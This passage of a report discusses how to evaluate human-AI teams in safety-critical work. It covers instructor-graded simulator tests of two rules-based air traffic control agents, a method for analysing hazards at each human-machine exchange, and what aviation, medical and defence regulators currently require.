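On most days the department looks better than before, because it doesn't begin to strain until it reaches 15 patients an hour. It used to strain at 12, but that gave a warning while it still had room for four more patients an hour. Now it fails soon after the strain begins. An annual report on ordinary performance would show the improvement but not the lost room to adapt.

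Woods and Wreathall expect successful organisations to use new capacity in this way. They cite Woods and Hollnagel's 2006 "Law of Stretched Systems", which holds that leaders respond to new capabilities by demanding a faster pace and greater efficiency. This uses up the spare capacity, as would happen if a screening clinic bought software and then cut radiologists' posts.

The plot is harder to draw for a hospital than for a metal bar. There is no standard measure of how far an organisation has stretched. A tester could count overtime hours, borrowed staff, postponed tasks and departures from normal procedure, but people often fill gaps without recording it. Teams may also misjudge how close they are to failure. Nobody can responsibly push a working hospital to its failure point, so data for the end of the curve have to come from simulation or a real disaster. Woods and Wreathall acknowledge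 that the analogy has limits. It is probably most useful for comparing the same unit before and after it adopts a tool.

### Assessment before use

If a tool is tested only after staff depend on it, the organisation may already have changed its staffing and procedures around it. Air traffic control offers an example of a much earlier test. Current software predicts flight paths and possible conflicts but does not recommend what to do, and controllers decide what instructions to give aircraft.

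*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assessed two experimental software agents with the framework that NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, uses for trainee controllers. The NATS basic course lasts five months and follows requirements from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional airspace called Medway.

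The researchers recreated the exercises in a simulator that the agents could use. The agents' developers could run the practice exercises freely, but the researchers held back three 30-minute examination exercises. An instructor watched the agent control traffic in each one, graded its competencies on a four-point scale and explained the grades in writing. A certified assessor then used all the reports to judge each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent passed only if every competency was satisfactory.

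Neither agent used machine learning. Hawk followed rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts, and Falcon used an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. The framework would work equally well for a learned agent, because the instructors judge what the agent does with the aircraft.

| Agent and date | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
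| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety even though neither let aircraft get closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Instructors also expect a controller's instructions to keep aircraft apart even if nobody gives another instruction, the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure separation in this sense.

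Instructor review is a good way to look for brittleness. Both agents would have had a perfect score on a count of collisions or near misses, because nothing went wrong during the exercises. But the instructors noticed that the agents had left too little protection in case something did.

Human judgement could make the grades unreliable, so the researchers had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by agents and others by trainees. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. This level of agreement is high enough to make the results informative, but a borderline agent could pass or fail depending on which instructor graded it.

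Designing the framework took a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. Assessing each agent then took only 90 minutes of simulated traffic, plus the instructors' and assessor's time. Hawk's developers also learned from the written reports what to fix. But if Hawk took the same three exercises in August, some of its improvement may have come from fixing faults specific to those exercises. Testing it on new ones would show whether it had improved beyond those three.

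The trial didn't measure joint performance, because each agent controlled the traffic alone. It also left out communication with pilots and the "human factors" part of the course, which covers how trainees cope with their own mistakes. The exercises come from the first stage of training, so passing them would show that an agent had mastered the basics. Its developers would still have to find out how controllers work with it and whether they could take over from it.

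*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another rules-based agent from the same British project, designed with some of this caution built in. Before giving an instruction, it simulates what would happen with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of communication. Controllers' first reactions suggest that its reasoning is much like theirs, but its developers had tested it only in simplified situations and had not yet completed a full evaluation.

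#### Hazard analysis of each exchange

Developers can look for trouble even earlier, before they have a working tool. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose examining every point at which information passes between a person and a machine. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and in what order.
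2. Mark every point at which one passes information to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each exchange.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms specific to the job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

They illustrate it with a hypothetical tool that recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A Boeing 787 had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

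For the exchange in which the controller reads the tool's recommendation, an analyst would ask about six possible weaknesses:

- **Accuracy:** how often is the recommended order acceptable?
- **Bias:** do bad recommendations follow a pattern, such as occurring mostly in fog?
- **Variability:** does the tool give the same answer twice in the same situation?
- **Stability:** does the whole order change when one aircraft is a few seconds late?
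- **Uncertainty:** does the controller learn that an arrival time is only a rough estimate?
- **Robustness:** does the advice get worse gradually, or suddenly, when traffic exceeds the level the designers planned for?

Suppose the recommended order keeps changing, so the controller can't make sense of it in time. After this happens a few times, the controller may ignore the tool even when it is right. A busy controller may instead follow the tool without understanding it. An analyst who considered only one of these responses would miss the danger of the other.

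Designers could make the display change only when a new order is clearly better, for example when it saves at least a minute. The recommendation would then be steadier but sometimes slightly out of date. Testing the display and controllers together could show whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

This kind of analysis costs little compared with redesigning a finished product. Its main weakness is that it can find only the failures its analysts think of, and it doesn't show how likely those failures are. It can also rest on a wrong assumption about people, as Boeing's hazard analysis of MCAS did. Larwood and colleagues haven't tested their method on a real system, so nobody knows how many faults it would catch that existing methods miss.

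### What regulators require

Of these methods, hazard analysis is the closest to being an established requirement. The National Academies note that national safety rules often draw on international risk-management standards, including some written for medical devices. Aircraft makers also have to classify the hazards of new functions, as Boeing did. But a maker can complete a conventional hazard analysis without testing how people respond to a learning system's mistakes.

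Aviation, medical and defence regulators do not seem to generally require Joint Activity Testing, withdrawal tests or recovery curves when an organisation adopts a learning system. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that guidance had progressed but safety-critical machine learning still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods.

The US Federal Aviation Administration usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, so it can ask for tests before the design is final. Its rules on recent take-offs and landings require pilots to practise, but they don't measure how well pilots fly without automation after years of using it. British law governs how human air traffic controllers train. Carvell and colleagues used that training standard for research, but they still have to discuss with the regulator how it might formally approve software.

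The US Food and Drug Administration sets minimum standards for the design and safety of medical devices. The National Academies point out that many machine-learning tools for imaging and diagnosis advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. The practitioner is a safeguard only if they notice bad advice, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that practitioners often don't. Reporting guidelines such as DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask medical researchers to cover human factors or human-AI interaction, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*. These guidelines cover how researchers report a study, but they don't require hospitals to run one.

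Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems when the Act's postponed rules take effect. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that Article 14, like the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for oversight without addressing how AI changes the overseer's decisions. A company could therefore let doctors overrule its tool without measuring whether they do so at the right times.

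Defence organisations have recognised the problem but have mostly produced guidance and research. In a 2021 briefing, IDA, a research institute that advises the US government on defence, told evaluators that they had to measure the human and the machine as a team as well as separately. It noted that the kind of team it had in mind had never been formally tested. *EDGE*, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop tools for designing and testing displays that help operators adapt when a situation departs from the plan. Neither the briefing nor the programme requires a military unit to test its people with a failing tool before using that tool in combat.

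All of these regulators need to consider updates. Most safety rules already require makers to manage changes and retest the system afterward, but the National Academies expect that these rules will need to be expanded for models that developers update repeatedly. An update that makes a tool slightly more accurate can also shift its errors to patients whom nurses have learned to leave to the tool. Retesting the software alone wouldn't detect this, so at least some retests have to include the people who use it.
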